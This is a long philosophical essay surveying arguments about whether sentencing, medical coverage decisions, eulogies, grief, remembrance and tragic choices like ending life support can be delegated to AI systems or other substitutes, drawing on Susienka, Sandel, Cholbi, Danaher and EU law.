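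To bear the weight of sentencing a man, a judge has to consider his circumstances, endorse the sentence as her own judgement, understand what it will mean for his life, and face the consequences of imposing it. Susienka also thinks that the judge should feel something about the decision, and that an institution should not divide the weight among so many members that none of them notices it.

Susienka grants that AI systems are agents in a rudimentary sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she denies that they can take up a responsibility or recognise anyone, partly because they do not share human vulnerability. A judge can lose her freedom or her children, and a doctor will probably be a patient one day. Susienka believes that this shared vulnerability gives rise to compassion and helps people judge well and communicate recognition sincerely. Her point about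 judging well resembles Sparrow's claim about life history and is open to the same doubts, but her point about communication is more promising. A bank's software can send a customer a warm birthday message when nobody at the bank has remembered her birthday. Similarly, the robber might receive a page of careful reasons when nobody has thought about him.

One reply is that an unbiased program would treat everybody as equals, because the same program would decide every case. Susienka answers that this would be equal treatment without recognition, since no judge would have seen any of them.

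One of her supporting arguments is weaker. She objects that a machine would judge her by her zip code or her parents' actions, and says we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But if the drug has helped two in a hundred patients with the same mutation, the woman has good reason to expect it won't help her, and a human oncologist would rely on the same figure. The objection applies better to COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, than to a present-day language model, which could read every letter sent to the court. Even if the woman accepts the statistic, though, she may want somebody to think about her before applying it.

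Having a human decider does not guarantee that the person affected gets any attention. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas 2024) opens with a passage from Plato about two kinds of human doctor. Slave doctors prescribe without explaining anything or listening to the patient, while the doctors of free citizens question the patient and his friends and treat him only with his consent. A judge who sentences thirty people in a morning may be closer to the slave doctor. Susienka can say that this judge wrongs the defendants and that they can demand better of her, which they cannot do with a program. That difference is real, but it matters less the more often judges fail to give defendants their attention.

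Susienka also thinks that delegation degrades the people who delegate. She follows the American philosopher John Dewey, who feared for democracies whose citizens no longer feel effective responsibility for their society. A judge who has to send a nineteen-year-old to prison for ten years may start to ask whether the statute is wrong, and Susienka expects fewer people to ask if machines apply the law. Van Grunsven (2026) makes a related case in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, drawing on Iris Murdoch's philosophy of moral perception. Both arguments rest on predictions about society, so they need a kind of evidence that the argument from recognition does not.

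### A signature on the output

An institution could try to meet the objection by having an employee review and sign each output. Susienka doubts that this is enough. She expects reviewers to rarely override the machine, because their psychology and their employer's interest in efficiency push them to agree with it. She quotes a Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung, which warns that people in this role may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Human review also adds another layer between the decision-maker and the person affected.

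There is some evidence of undue agreement in medicine. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that "false confirmation" errors affect between 5 and 30 per cent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the system are. These errors occur when the AI agrees with a view the doctor has already reached and the doctor stops questioning it. Systems that explained their reasoning did not meaningfully reduce the problem. However, a doctor who worked through the case before accepting a mistaken confirmation has still borne the weight in Susienka's sense, so here too a decision can give the patient recognition without being accurate.

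European law already requires more than a human signature. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires institutions that use these systems to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Omeljančiuk and colleagues object that a hospital can have a working override and still penalise the doctor who uses it, because overriding takes staff time and may mean further tests.

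A judge who rarely overrides the program has not necessarily stopped thinking. If the program is nearly always right, a conscientious judge who reads every file will nearly always agree with it. A better test is whether she could tell the robber in her own words why he is getting four years and not three. One way to ensure this would be to have her write down a provisional sentence before she sees the program's figure. The program would then only assist her, but this would use up most of the time it was supposed to save.

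### Judges who could stand trial

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) propose role-reversibility, the condition that whoever judges could also come to be judged under the same rules. They offer it as an alternative to the common defence of human judgement, that people catch errors machines miss, which they think will weaken as the technology improves. Defendants can seldom tell whether a judge has recognised them, because they cannot inspect her mind. Her position, on which role-reversibility depends, is much easier to establish.

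They present this as an account of democratic equality. If the participants could in some meaningful sense change places, the person judging thinks "there but for the grace of God", and the judgement becomes an exercise of self-rule. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members go home after the trial to live under the law they have just applied. They claim that this explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep it, but not that it is why jury trials arose.

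Whether a human decider meets the condition depends on how likely the reversal must be. The robbery statute applies to the judge, but a woman of sixty with a good salary and a pension is very unlikely to rob a shop. If being subject to the law is enough, every judge meets the condition, even one who cannot imagine being a defendant, but many judges fail it if the prospect has to be realistic. The idea fits illness better than crime, because an insurer's medical reviewer may well be seriously ill some day and may even hold the same policy. But the condition is based on democracy, and a private insurer that refuses to pay for a drug is not exercising anyone's self-rule, so the patient would need a different argument for a human decider.

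Role-reversibility also treats prosecutors and defence lawyers differently. Henderson (2019), in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, suggests that a prosecutor's role seems to include decisions for which a human is intrinsically important, because prosecutors can decline to bring charges with almost no review. Defence counsel's role, by contrast, would seem fully open to automation. The robber might prefer the reverse, since his lawyer is the one person in the courtroom who is on his side. But role-reversibility only limits who may have power over him, so it doesn't help him if he mainly wants human company.

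Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. Democratic government could therefore need role-reversibility only while the judges are human. For example, people object to a ruler who is above the law because he can be cruel without consequences for himself and can bend the rules for his friends. Subjecting him to his own rules discourages both. A sentencing program has no friends to favour, and a court could guard against cruelty by auditing the program's sentences.

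Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would not accept that the condition is only a safeguard. They later described it as a deontic reason for human judgement, one that holds even if machines produce better results in every respect. But citizens could still rule themselves while delegating sentencing to a program, if they voted to adopt it, lived under it themselves and could vote to scrap it. Everyone who chose the rules would then be subject to them, although the program would not. To rule out this arrangement, defenders of the condition have to explain why whoever applies the rules to a particular defendant must also be subject to them, and they do so by appealing to mercy.

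In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi opposes machine judges on the separate ground that their outputs do not rest on the rationales a valid judgment needs.

### Whether a machine could show mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy is impossible to automate "even in principle". A February 2026 lecture by Brennan-Marquez offers a reason. According to UConn School of Law's summary, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he contrasted justice, which concerns what people deserve, with mercy, which is by definition undeserved and cannot be fully explained by legal rules. The summary makes the weaker claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate".

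One could argue that a program cannot show mercy, because mercy is leniency that someone gives for a reason without creating an entitlement. If a program takes a year off the sentence of every first offender with young children, each of them can claim that year as a matter of justice. If it takes off a year at random, the reduction is a lottery and isn't given for a reason.

This is a good objection to writing mercy down as a rule, but human judges face the same difficulty. If a judge spares one father and imprisons another, the second will want to know why. *Two Puzzles About Mercy* (Markosian 2013) traces the problem to Anselm, who asked how anyone could be both just and merciful if justice means giving people what they deserve and mercy means treating them less harshly than that. Markosian adds that people have "wildly divergent intuitions" about supposed cases of mercy. Such disagreement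 about what mercy is makes it hard to prove that a machine cannot show it.

On some accounts, the impossibility largely disappears. *Mercy in Context* describes Martha Nussbaum's view that a merciful judge sees a defendant much as a reader sees a character in a novel, within the story of a whole life and its hardships. The reasons for this kind of mercy are in that story, and a language model can already pick out many of them from a file. But it arguably cannot relent. Someone who forgives a debt gives up a claim, and a judge who shows mercy gives up part of the public's claim on the public's behalf. A program has no claim of its own to give up, though a legislature could perhaps authorise it to waive the public's.

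Scholars also dispute whether courts should show mercy at all. Gray (2024) cites Jeffrie Murphy, who condemns mercy as a vice born of sentimentality, and Dan Markel, who argues that mercy to an offender undermines reciprocity and fair dealing. Tasioulas notes that Kant considered it the highest injustice outside a narrow exception. Mercy's defenders, who include Nussbaum, Antony Duff and Tasioulas himself, have a strong reply, because a system that only ever applied its rules would sometimes be cruel. Gray reports that they value mercy as a corrective to that cruelty.

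A more practical objection concerns who receives mercy. *Mercy in Extremis, In-Group Bias, and Stranger Blindness* argues that once people see someone as a stranger, they find it harder to notice when that person merits mercy. One of its case studies is a New Orleans hospital after Hurricane Katrina, where doctors and nurses probably euthanised several patients. Role-reversibility, the fact that a judge could be in the defendant's place, offers little protection against this bias. A judge whose son was once arrested for drunk driving readily thinks "there but for the grace of God" about another drunk driver, but much less readily about a defendant from a part of town she has never visited. The defendants she finds hardest to identify with therefore have the most reason to want a program to decide their cases.

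If mercy is undeserved by definition, the robber cannot have a right to it. At most, he could have a right to a decider capable of showing it.

### Suffering as a call for an answer

The insurer's refusal also raises the question of what the woman with cancer is owed. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, bioethicists in Lithuania, draw on the American physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who held that clinical judgement must settle what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They accept that machines help diagnose patients and list treatments, but think what should be done depends on practical wisdom about the patient's values and situation.

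The paper also draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who thought that meeting another person face to face places one under an obligation. On this view, suffering is a call, and the person who meets it has to respond. An algorithm can process the signs of suffering but cannot receive it as a call. The paper says that if a hospital delegated this responsibility to an algorithm, the patient would have nobody to entrust with her vulnerability, and that this could amount to negligence that violates her dignity.

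If evidence shows that a tool reduces errors at some clinical task, they consider unjustified refusal to use it a professional failure. But they hold that greater accuracy obliges clinicians only to consult the tool, not to defer to it.

The argument strongly supports giving the woman a doctor who listens, explains the refusal and goes on caring for her. It gives less support to letting that doctor decide whether the insurer pays. The doctor sees her face, but not the faces of other patients whose treatment the same money might buy. Levinas accepted that once a third person is involved, we have to compare claims, and that justice begins there. Transplant services already rank patients for donor livers by a score based largely on blood tests, and a doctor can still respond fully to a patient whose score is too low. The Levinasian objection also applies to many human deciders, such as an insurance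 reviewer who reads a form and ticks "refuse" without responding to the patient as a person.

The Catholic Church has made a version of the dignity view its official position. *Antiqua et nova*, a note issued by two Vatican departments in January 2025, says that human worth comes from being created in the image of God and does not depend on intelligence or skill. It insists that decisions about a patient's treatment, and the responsibility for them, must stay with human beings, and warns that replacing carers with machines could worsen the loneliness of illness. Pope Francis had said in 2023 that algorithms must not be allowed to exclude compassion, mercy and forgiveness. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* has since denied that AI systems have experiences.

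For a believer, this foundation is very secure, because no improvement in machines could weaken a dignity that comes from God. It persuades fewer people outside the Church. It is also incomplete, because showing that every patient has inherent dignity doesn't show that a machine's decision violates it. The argument needs a further step, such as Susienka's account of recognition.

### The defendant who would rather have the shorter sentence

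Now suppose the program and the human experts disagree. The program would give the robber four years, while the judges at his court would give him five on average, with sentences ranging from two to nine depending on the judge. He may well prefer an expected extra year of freedom to being sentenced by a judge who looks him in the eye.

Tasioulas sets out the legal case for letting AI decide cases, though he doubts that AI could be as consistent as promised. Eugene Volokh would in principle let AI replace judges if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' did. Richard Susskind argues that people should judge a decision-maker by its results, not by how it works. Cass Sunstein hopes that algorithms will reduce "noise", or unwanted variation in judgments. A judge may be harsher after her football team loses, some judges are harsher than others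 overall, and judges differ in which kinds of case they treat most harshly. Tasioulas also cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, so for many people the realistic alternative to a machine is a long wait.

Susienka partly concedes the point. She does not want to stop people who want AI judges from having them, and she mentions those who have suffered a pattern of biased treatment. She also allows that a machine may sometimes be the best option overall. If the robber freely chooses the program, he has waived something he was entitled to, and it is hard to say that the court has wronged him. The harm Susienka expects to judges and citizens would remain, but it would be odd to make him serve an extra year to prevent it.

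The defenders' best answer is that he should not have to make this choice. He was always owed a fair sentence, and if the judges are erratic, the court ought to correct them. It could show the judge the program's figure and require her to justify in writing any sentence above it. He would then keep a human judge and get most of the program's consistency. This works if showing judges the figure achieves most of what letting the program decide would. If judges who depart from the figure usually make the sentence worse, some defendants will spend extra months in prison so that the court can go on giving everyone a human judge. The defenders would then need to say how many extra months recognition is worth, which none of them does.

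Those who think an offender is owed a human decider can also appeal to Duff's long-standing argument that punishment communicates a community's censure to the offender. If so, a program that merely assigns a prison term leaves out part of the punishment, because nobody has told the offender that he did wrong. This is a good reason for a human being to address him in court, but a weaker reason for that person to set the length of the sentence, since the conviction and the statute already express condemnation of the crime.

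Letting people choose between a program and a human judge is fair only if they can realistically choose either. If the program is available tomorrow and seeing a human judge means waiting eighteen months in jail, nearly everyone will choose the program, and their choice will show very little about how much they value being recognised by another person.

### The right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public deliberation should settle which ones. She expects these cases to concern liberty, health and relationships. The right needs some such limit. Red light cameras, as Sparks and Jayaram point out, can already issue tickets without a police officer, and few motorists want anyone to bear the moral weight of a traffic fine.

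She takes the idea partly from Tasioulas's *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), which opposes treating ethics as a matter of satisfying as many preferences as possible. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* gives the right to a human decision as an example of the new human rights that Tasioulas is developing for an age of AI. His version would prohibit machines from making certain decisions and let people opt out of or appeal others. The robber could choose the program under an opt-out but not under a prohibition.

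The American law professor Aziz Huq comes closer to rejecting the right in his article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), although Susienka also names him as an advocate of it. Huq found that a general right could not be justified by accuracy, by people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, by individual treatment, or by harm to third parties. He proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in most cases instead. Under that right, the robber could demand a program that was properly tested and did not discriminate, but not a human judge.

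Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, often cited as proof that such a right already exists, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data, so a European insurer would generally need the woman's explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest, to let a program alone refuse her claim.

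In its recitals, the explanatory statements that precede the articles, the regulation bases this on the need for fair and transparent processing, correcting inaccuracies, and preventing discrimination. Most of these reasons concern outcomes, and none is an appeal to recognition respect. The rule's history is more mixed. When the European Commission was drafting its predecessor in the early 1990s, it worried that an apparently objective result from a machine would lead human deciders to abdicate their responsibilities, which is close to what Susienka fears.

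The regulation would not help the robber, because it does not cover criminal sentencing. A separate EU directive on data in policing and criminal justice prohibits solely automated decisions that harm a person, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Both measures therefore let governments permit automated decisions, and offer human intervention mainly as a remedy afterwards.

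Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it also seems that an institution could avoid it by having an employee sign at the end, which is the kind of signature Susienka distrusts. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, an insurer whose staff always followed the program's refusals should not escape Article 22 just because one of them had signed the woman's letter.

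## Whether mourning, remembering and tragic choices can be handed over

If defendants had a right to a human decision, any competent human judge would satisfy it. The daughter at the bedside may want to act herself. If a member of the hospital's ethics committee mourned her father for her, spoke about him at the funeral and told the doctors to stop the ventilator, she might still feel that she had failed to do these things herself. This objection to delegation concerns the person who hands the act over, so it applies to human substitutes as well as to machines.

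### The apology company and the wedding speech

The philosopher Michael Sandel considered such acts when asking what money cannot buy. In his lecture *Markets, Morals, and Civic Life* (2005), he described the Tianjin Apology company in China, which would apologise to a client's estranged lover or business partner for a fee. Its twenty employees, among them lawyers and teachers, were middle-aged graduates who wore sombre suits and had extra training in counselling. They probably apologised more gracefully than their clients would have. Sandel asked his audience whether a bought apology would satisfy them, and thought the answer might depend on the circumstances or even the price.

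In a later essay for Boston Review, Sandel added the example of the wedding toast. For $149, a best man could fill in a questionnaire on one website and receive a custom speech within three business days. Another site sold ready-made speeches for $19.95. Sandel imagines a toast that moves the couple to tears until they learn that their friend bought it. Most people would then value it less. He says that if the speech works only because the couple do not know where it came from, that is a reason to suspect it is a corrupt version of the real thing.

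Sandel compares these cases with two clearer ones. A hired friend is not a friend, because the payment destroys what the buyer wanted. A bought kidney works as well as a donated one, so any objection to selling kidneys must have a different basis. The toast and the apology fall between the two, because buying them reduces their value without destroying it.

The problem does not depend on money. A best man who copied his speech from a free website would disappoint the couple for much the same reason: he used someone else's words in place of his own. This suggests a test that also applies to machines: if the product were identical, would the person still have done the act? A man whose program orders the groceries he would have ordered has done his shopping. With the apology, the answer depends on the client. He has apologised through a messenger, however clumsily, if he tells the company exactly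 what he did and admits that it was wrong, but not if he pays it to make a quarrel go away, even if the employee's words are perfect.

Economists explain objections to substitutes differently. Joel Waldfogel estimates that holiday presents waste 20 per cent of their value, because people choose better for themselves than others choose for them, and he would usually prefer to give cash. This is the outcome claim applied to presents. Gregory Mankiw replies that a well-chosen gift carries information, since the effort it took shows a girlfriend that she is loved. On his account, machine-written eulogies would matter because mourners could no longer infer devotion from a good speech, and the daughter could make up for that with some other sign that took effort. Sandel disagrees with both economists, and is the only one of the three to make a constitutive claim. He thinks that giving attentively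 is one way of loving someone, and that love is not a private fact that one person reports to another.

Debra Satz, in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, agrees with Sandel that markets shape human relationships. But she argues that worries about corruption offer little guidance beyond the few cases, such as friendship, where a sale destroys the good. Volberg (2015), in *What Money Could Buy*, disputes Sandel's case more broadly. Satz's criticism also applies to the test, which is clear for acts that cannot exist without a particular person but does not settle how much poorer other acts become when someone else performs them. Convention also matters. Few people mind that a president has speechwriters, and mourners accept a eulogy from a priest who never met the dead man, because everyone knows how such speeches are prepared.

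### Grief

Nobody can feel the daughter's grief for her, because any grief her uncle feels is his own and does not replace hers. Delegating grief is therefore logically impossible, and a rule against it would prohibit nothing. She could, however, avoid grieving, or let a machine take over the activities through which people grieve, which leaves the question of what she would lose by doing either.

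In *Finding the Good in Grief*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi (2017) discusses Meursault, the narrator of Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, whom a jury condemns largely because he did not weep for his mother. Cholbi pities Meursault rather than envying him for being spared grief, which is painful and sometimes even fatal. He rejects the idea that the pain is merely something to endure for a benefit, like the sting of an injection, because then the best possible grief would be painless. He compares it to the pain of distance running, which he came to welcome without finding it pleasant, because it was part of something worth doing. Similarly, taking Juliet's suicide out of Shakespeare's play would make it a different play rather than a better one.

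Cholbi holds that we grieve for people in whom we have invested our "practical identity", Christine Korsgaard's term for the description under which a person values herself. After her father's death, the daughter can no longer be the person who phones him every Sunday. In *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness* (2021), Cholbi describes grief as an active kind of attention, through which the daughter would work out who she can be without him. Her emotions are evidence she has to interpret. Anxiety might come from losing a parent who made her feel safe, or it might repeat what she felt as a child with a parent who never did. Cholbi also mentions the guilt someone may feel about medical decisions she made for a sibling who has since died. On this view, the daughter's guilt about the ventilator would be part of what she has to understand about her relationship with her father.

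A program that had read all the messages between a grieving woman and the man she mourns might help her interpret her grief. It might even correctly identify that she had arranged her life around winning his approval. But Cholbi thinks a person grieves well when she recognises her new practical identity and also finds it worthy of endorsement, and nobody can endorse it for her. His defence of grief is still partly instrumental. He thinks the pain is good to the extent that it belongs to an activity that can lead to self-knowledge, and he admits that it may not. Some people learn very little about themselves from grief, and he gives them little reason to refuse a drug or machine that would shorten it.

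Martha Nussbaum's account depends less on results. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), she argues that emotions are judgements about the importance of things we do not control. The daughter may know that her father is dead, inform his bank and choose a coffin before she has taken in what has happened. For Nussbaum, taking it in is itself grief, rather than something that causes grief. A program can print the sentence "an irreplaceable person has died", but the judgement is about the father's place in the daughter's own life, so only she can make it. Many philosophers doubt that emotions are judgements, but they can still agree that the daughter cannot delegate her grief, because it is hers.

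The eulogy is different, because a program can write one, and possibly a better one than hers. Mourners might mind if they found out, as experiments on machine-written condolences suggest, but the greater loss may be the daughter's. If grief is a form of attention, an evening spent deciding which stories about her father are true, and which she can bear to tell, is part of her mourning. If a program writes the speech in thirty seconds, she skips that evening. But a daughter who finds writing difficult may need help to say what she means, and she can accept it and still do the thinking herself, which matters more than how many of the sentences are her own.

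Justin Eisinga (2026), in *Sorrow is Not an Inefficiency*, defends a Christian version of this view. He supports people with disabilities through crisis and loss, and writes that such encounters "cannot be automated or optimized". As a teenager, he used to cycle across town to have lunch with his grandmother, who had Alzheimer's disease and could not remember his name. A machine might have kept her company just as pleasantly, but her grandson would not have visited her. Eisinga also calls outsourcing memory and presence to an algorithm a counterfeit of resurrection. That stronger objection depends on his belief that God will raise the dead, which requires them to be truly dead.

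### Remembering the dead

Machines already store much of what people forget, but a record does not always make up for a particular person's forgetting. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit opens *The Ethics of Memory* (2002) with an army officer who could not recall, in an interview, the name of a young soldier who had died under his command. Many people were outraged that he had forgotten, even though the army presumably had the name on file.

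Margalit thinks duties to remember arise mainly from "thick" relations, such as those with family, friends and a community with a common past. We have only "thin" relations with humanity in general, and these create few such duties, chiefly to remember crimes that attack the idea of a shared humanity. Caring about someone includes remembering them, so it would be strange for the daughter to say she loved her father but never think of him again. Jeffrey Blustein, in *The Moral Demands of Memory* (2008), emphasises that remembrance expresses love and respect for the dead, which gives it value apart from its effects. Both views explain why a server full of photographs does not fulfil the daughter's duty. The server can preserve the means of remembering her father, but it has no relationship with him and no love to express.

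Margalit also describes shared memory as a division of labour, in which archives, monuments and calendars hold what no single person could. Machines fit into this easily. The daughter still remembers her father if her phone reminds her of the anniversary and she stops work to think about him, but not if it posts a tribute under her name every year without her noticing. Chatbots can also produce false memories, but even if the tribute were accurate, she would not have remembered him.

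The role of moral witness cannot be handed over, even to another person. Margalit uses the term "moral witness" for someone who testifies to suffering that an evil regime inflicted, and who was personally at risk from it. A recording can preserve everything a survivor said, but when the last survivor dies, neither a machine nor a historian can take over as the witness, because the events did not happen to them.

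Some religious customs allow people to pay others to perform rites for the dead. In late medieval England, people left money for priests to say masses for their souls, and some Jewish families still pay someone to recite the Kaddish, the mourner's prayer, when no relative can. Those who follow these customs do not regard them as fraud. If a rite is meant to benefit the dead, it matters most that a suitable person performs it properly, but paying for it is at best a small part of what a son owes if the rite is meant to express his love. Applying the test to a ceremony therefore requires deciding what the ceremony is for, and people within the same tradition may disagree about that.

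### Regret and authorship

Unlike grief, a choice can pass to someone else, as the hospital's 80 per cent rule shows, so the daughter needs a reason to keep it. Bernard Williams offered a possible one in his essay *Moral Luck* (1976). He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders regret the child's death, but the driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, the special regret people have for harm they themselves caused. He may want to make amends even though there is nothing to forgive. His friends will tell him it was not his fault, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

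If the daughter has the ventilator turned off, she may feel something similar, even if she chose rightly. If the program decides, perhaps nobody will, and some people find it disturbing that no one would feel personal regret for a man's death. But delegation might not have this effect. Williams allowed that people can feel agent-regret about acts in which they merely took part, and a daughter who agreed to the hospital's rule took part. We also have no reason to perform an act just because a feeling would be appropriate after it. Nobody should run over a child to feel what the driver feels. Agent-regret helps to describe how a decent person responds after deciding, but it doesn't settle whether she should have been the one to decide.

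A more direct reason comes from Kozlovski's (2023) Tech Policy Press essay *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, which applies an idea that the philosopher Ruth Chang has developed over two decades. Someone choosing between careers in music and accounting may conclude that neither is better, because one offers artistic pleasure and the other security. The two careers are not equally good either. If they were, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would settle the choice, and it usually doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par".

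In ordinary decisions we look for the best answer, but when two options are on a par there isn't one, so more data will not reveal it. Kozlovski argues that the chooser has to commit herself to one option, and that her commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. If she commits to a career in music over a more secure one, she becomes a person who puts music before security. An algorithm could easily pick a career for her, but she would then have given up some of her power to shape who she is.

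Holding the constitutive claim may do the least harm here. If the options are truly on a par, no machine can choose better than a person, so nobody suffers a worse result because a person chose. But it is hard to know when options are on a par. They can seem so when one is in fact better and the chooser hasn't noticed, and then she would do well to look at the program's analysis before committing herself.

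Kozlovski's argument works best for choices about one's own life. As her father's surrogate, the daughter is supposed to follow substituted judgement, which means choosing what he would have chosen. She would be abusing her position if she used his death to express her own values. She can draw on them only where his values give no answer, and even then the choice is partly about his life. Kozlovski also thinks that societies make hard choices, such as whether scarce health care should go to the worst off or to those who would benefit most. But a society could make that commitment by voting and let a program apply it, so his argument does not require a person to decide each case.

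### Danaher's case for letting machines choose

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, also starts from choices that no calculation can resolve, but he treats them as a reason to delegate to machines. In a tragic choice, as he describes it, a person must sacrifice one obligation or value to another, and whatever she does leaves a moral stain. One of his examples is a physician who can save an eighty-year-old or a fifty-year-old but not both.

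Some philosophers deny that this is a real dilemma, arguing that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the physician never had a duty to save both patients. Others would compare the years of healthy life that each choice would save and conclude that one duty outweighs the other. Danaher answers with a contrast he takes from Williams. A man who believes he married on a Friday drops the belief entirely when he learns it was a Saturday. But a man who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, may go on wishing he had seen New York. Danaher argues that moral conflicts are like the holiday choice, so the physician still feels an obligation to the patient she did not save.

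Danaher, following the philosopher Lisa Tessman, gives two reasons why such conflicts are common. Values such as freedom and welfare cannot be measured on a single scale, and each person is unique, so a duty to one person cannot be exchanged for a duty to another. Both reasons are controversial, but he thinks his argument holds even if people are only uncertain about them, because uncertainty is enough to leave a decision-maker wondering whether she sacrificed the wrong thing.

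He describes three ways people cope. One is "illusionism", in which they persuade themselves that there is no conflict, like those who worry about the climate and keep flying. This protects them from distress and endless indecision, but it depends on ignoring the truth and may collapse when someone points it out.

Danaher uses "delegation" for handing the choice to anyone or anything else, including another person or a coin. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly can take the dispute to an arbitrator, who then has to decide what a fair division is. This kind of delegation shifts the burden of choosing from them to her. To show how heavy such a burden can be, Danaher cites Facebook's content moderators, who view traumatic material so that users don't have to. People who always delegate may also fail to develop moral judgement of their own.

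The remaining strategy, "responsibilisation", is to make the choice and live with it. Many philosophers would admire this most, because people who do it face the truth and build character. Danaher thinks it can also do harm. We are quick to blame people, and a tragic choice always neglects some value for which we can blame them. The person who chose may also suffer for years over a problem that had no good solution.

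In Danaher's view, machines reduce the burden of delegation because existing ones feel no distress. The daughter could be spared the choice without her father's doctor having to bear it. But she is spared only if everybody accepts that the choice was not her responsibility. The machine cannot be responsible either, which leaves a responsibility gap. Most writers want to close such gaps, but Danaher thinks we should sometimes welcome them. He limits his proposal to tragic choices and to systems that we have reason to think are reliable and engage with the values at stake. He also accepts that delegation could weaken moral agency, and that a machine capable of suffering would not offer the same advantage.

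Danaher considers the objection that a lottery might do as well as AI, since sailors on a sinking raft can draw lots. He accepts lotteries where the claims are equal, but says a hospital system dividing money among many treatments needs a method that weighs them. Another objection comes from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that managers who let a machine allocate the money are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be entirely justified even when every possible allocation wrongs someone, because the managers choose who divides the money but not how it is divided.

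Companies might also use machines to avoid responsibility. Critics accuse Facebook of doing this when it blamed a complex algorithm for anti-Semitic advertising on its platform. Danaher wants open deliberation before anyone hands a tragic choice to a machine, and suggests using social insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm. Finally, algorithms can make tragic choices harder to ignore. The dispute about the COMPAS risk scores showed that no system can satisfy every attractive definition of fairness at once, so designers have to choose among them. Danaher concedes that algorithms can expose such choices, but says that designers could sometimes make a system deliberately opaque so that nobody has to see the trade-off.

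This last answer fits badly with his own conditions. If nobody can see how a system weighs one life against another, people can judge it only by how often it has been right, which they can't check when no answer is right. Deliberate opacity also looks a lot like illusionism, which he considers the least morally attractive strategy.

Danaher's point about blame also supports an argument against delegation. If it is unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, it is unfair to blame the daughter, and the hospital can tell her so without using a machine. Danaher thinks our habits of blame are so strong that we may need machines to break them. But guilt is more than a fear of what other people will say. A daughter who let a threshold determine the choice might feel for years that she had abandoned her father when he needed her.

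### Whether the burden is worth bearing

Danaher treats the distress of choosing as something to reduce. The accounts of grief suggest that some of that distress is an appropriate response to a real loss. If the daughter felt nothing after ending her father's treatment, we would think she had not understood what had happened. However, much of this pain is grief, which she will feel whoever turned off the ventilator. Delegating the decision might spare her the separate fear that she let him die too soon, and it is harder to see why she should keep that fear. Some relatives who make these decisions remain distressed long afterwards.

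Grief can also distort the decision. According to a blog's summary of Cholbi's book *Grief*, he accepts that people already grieving for a dying relative may make irrational medical choices on the relative's behalf. So the daughter's attachment to her father, which makes her the right person to mourn him, may also make her a worse judge of when to stop treating him.

Another worry is that people who hand over hard choices will lose the ability to make them. Sandel's essay recounts a 1970s version of this dispute, in which the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that altruism was a scarce resource that society should avoid using up recklessly. Sandel replies that our capacity for love and benevolence grows with practice, and that a couple who saved up their love for emergencies would probably have less of it. A machine that took over the hardest decisions might save a doctor's compassion for her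 patients if Arrow is right, but might leave her with less compassion for them if Sandel is.

Sandel cites a Swiss survey as evidence that new methods can displace moral motives. In 1993, 51 per cent of residents in the village of Wolfenschiessen said they would accept a nuclear waste site. When economists added a hypothetical annual payment, support fell to 25 per cent, and raising the offer to as much as $8,700 a person made no difference. Of those who rejected the payment, 83 per cent said they could not be bribed. The survey supports Sandel's claim about money, though it recorded only what people said they would do. It does not show that people's moral judgement deteriorates when machines decide for them, which would take years of observation to establish.

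If it does deteriorate, some people have more to lose than others. Most of us decide about a parent's life support once or twice, so the daughter has little practice to lose. An intensive care doctor regularly makes such decisions and teaches younger doctors to make them. If a program took over all of them, the hospital might eventually have nobody able to notice when it was wrong. This is a good reason to keep doctors in practice, but they could stay in practice by deciding only some of the cases.

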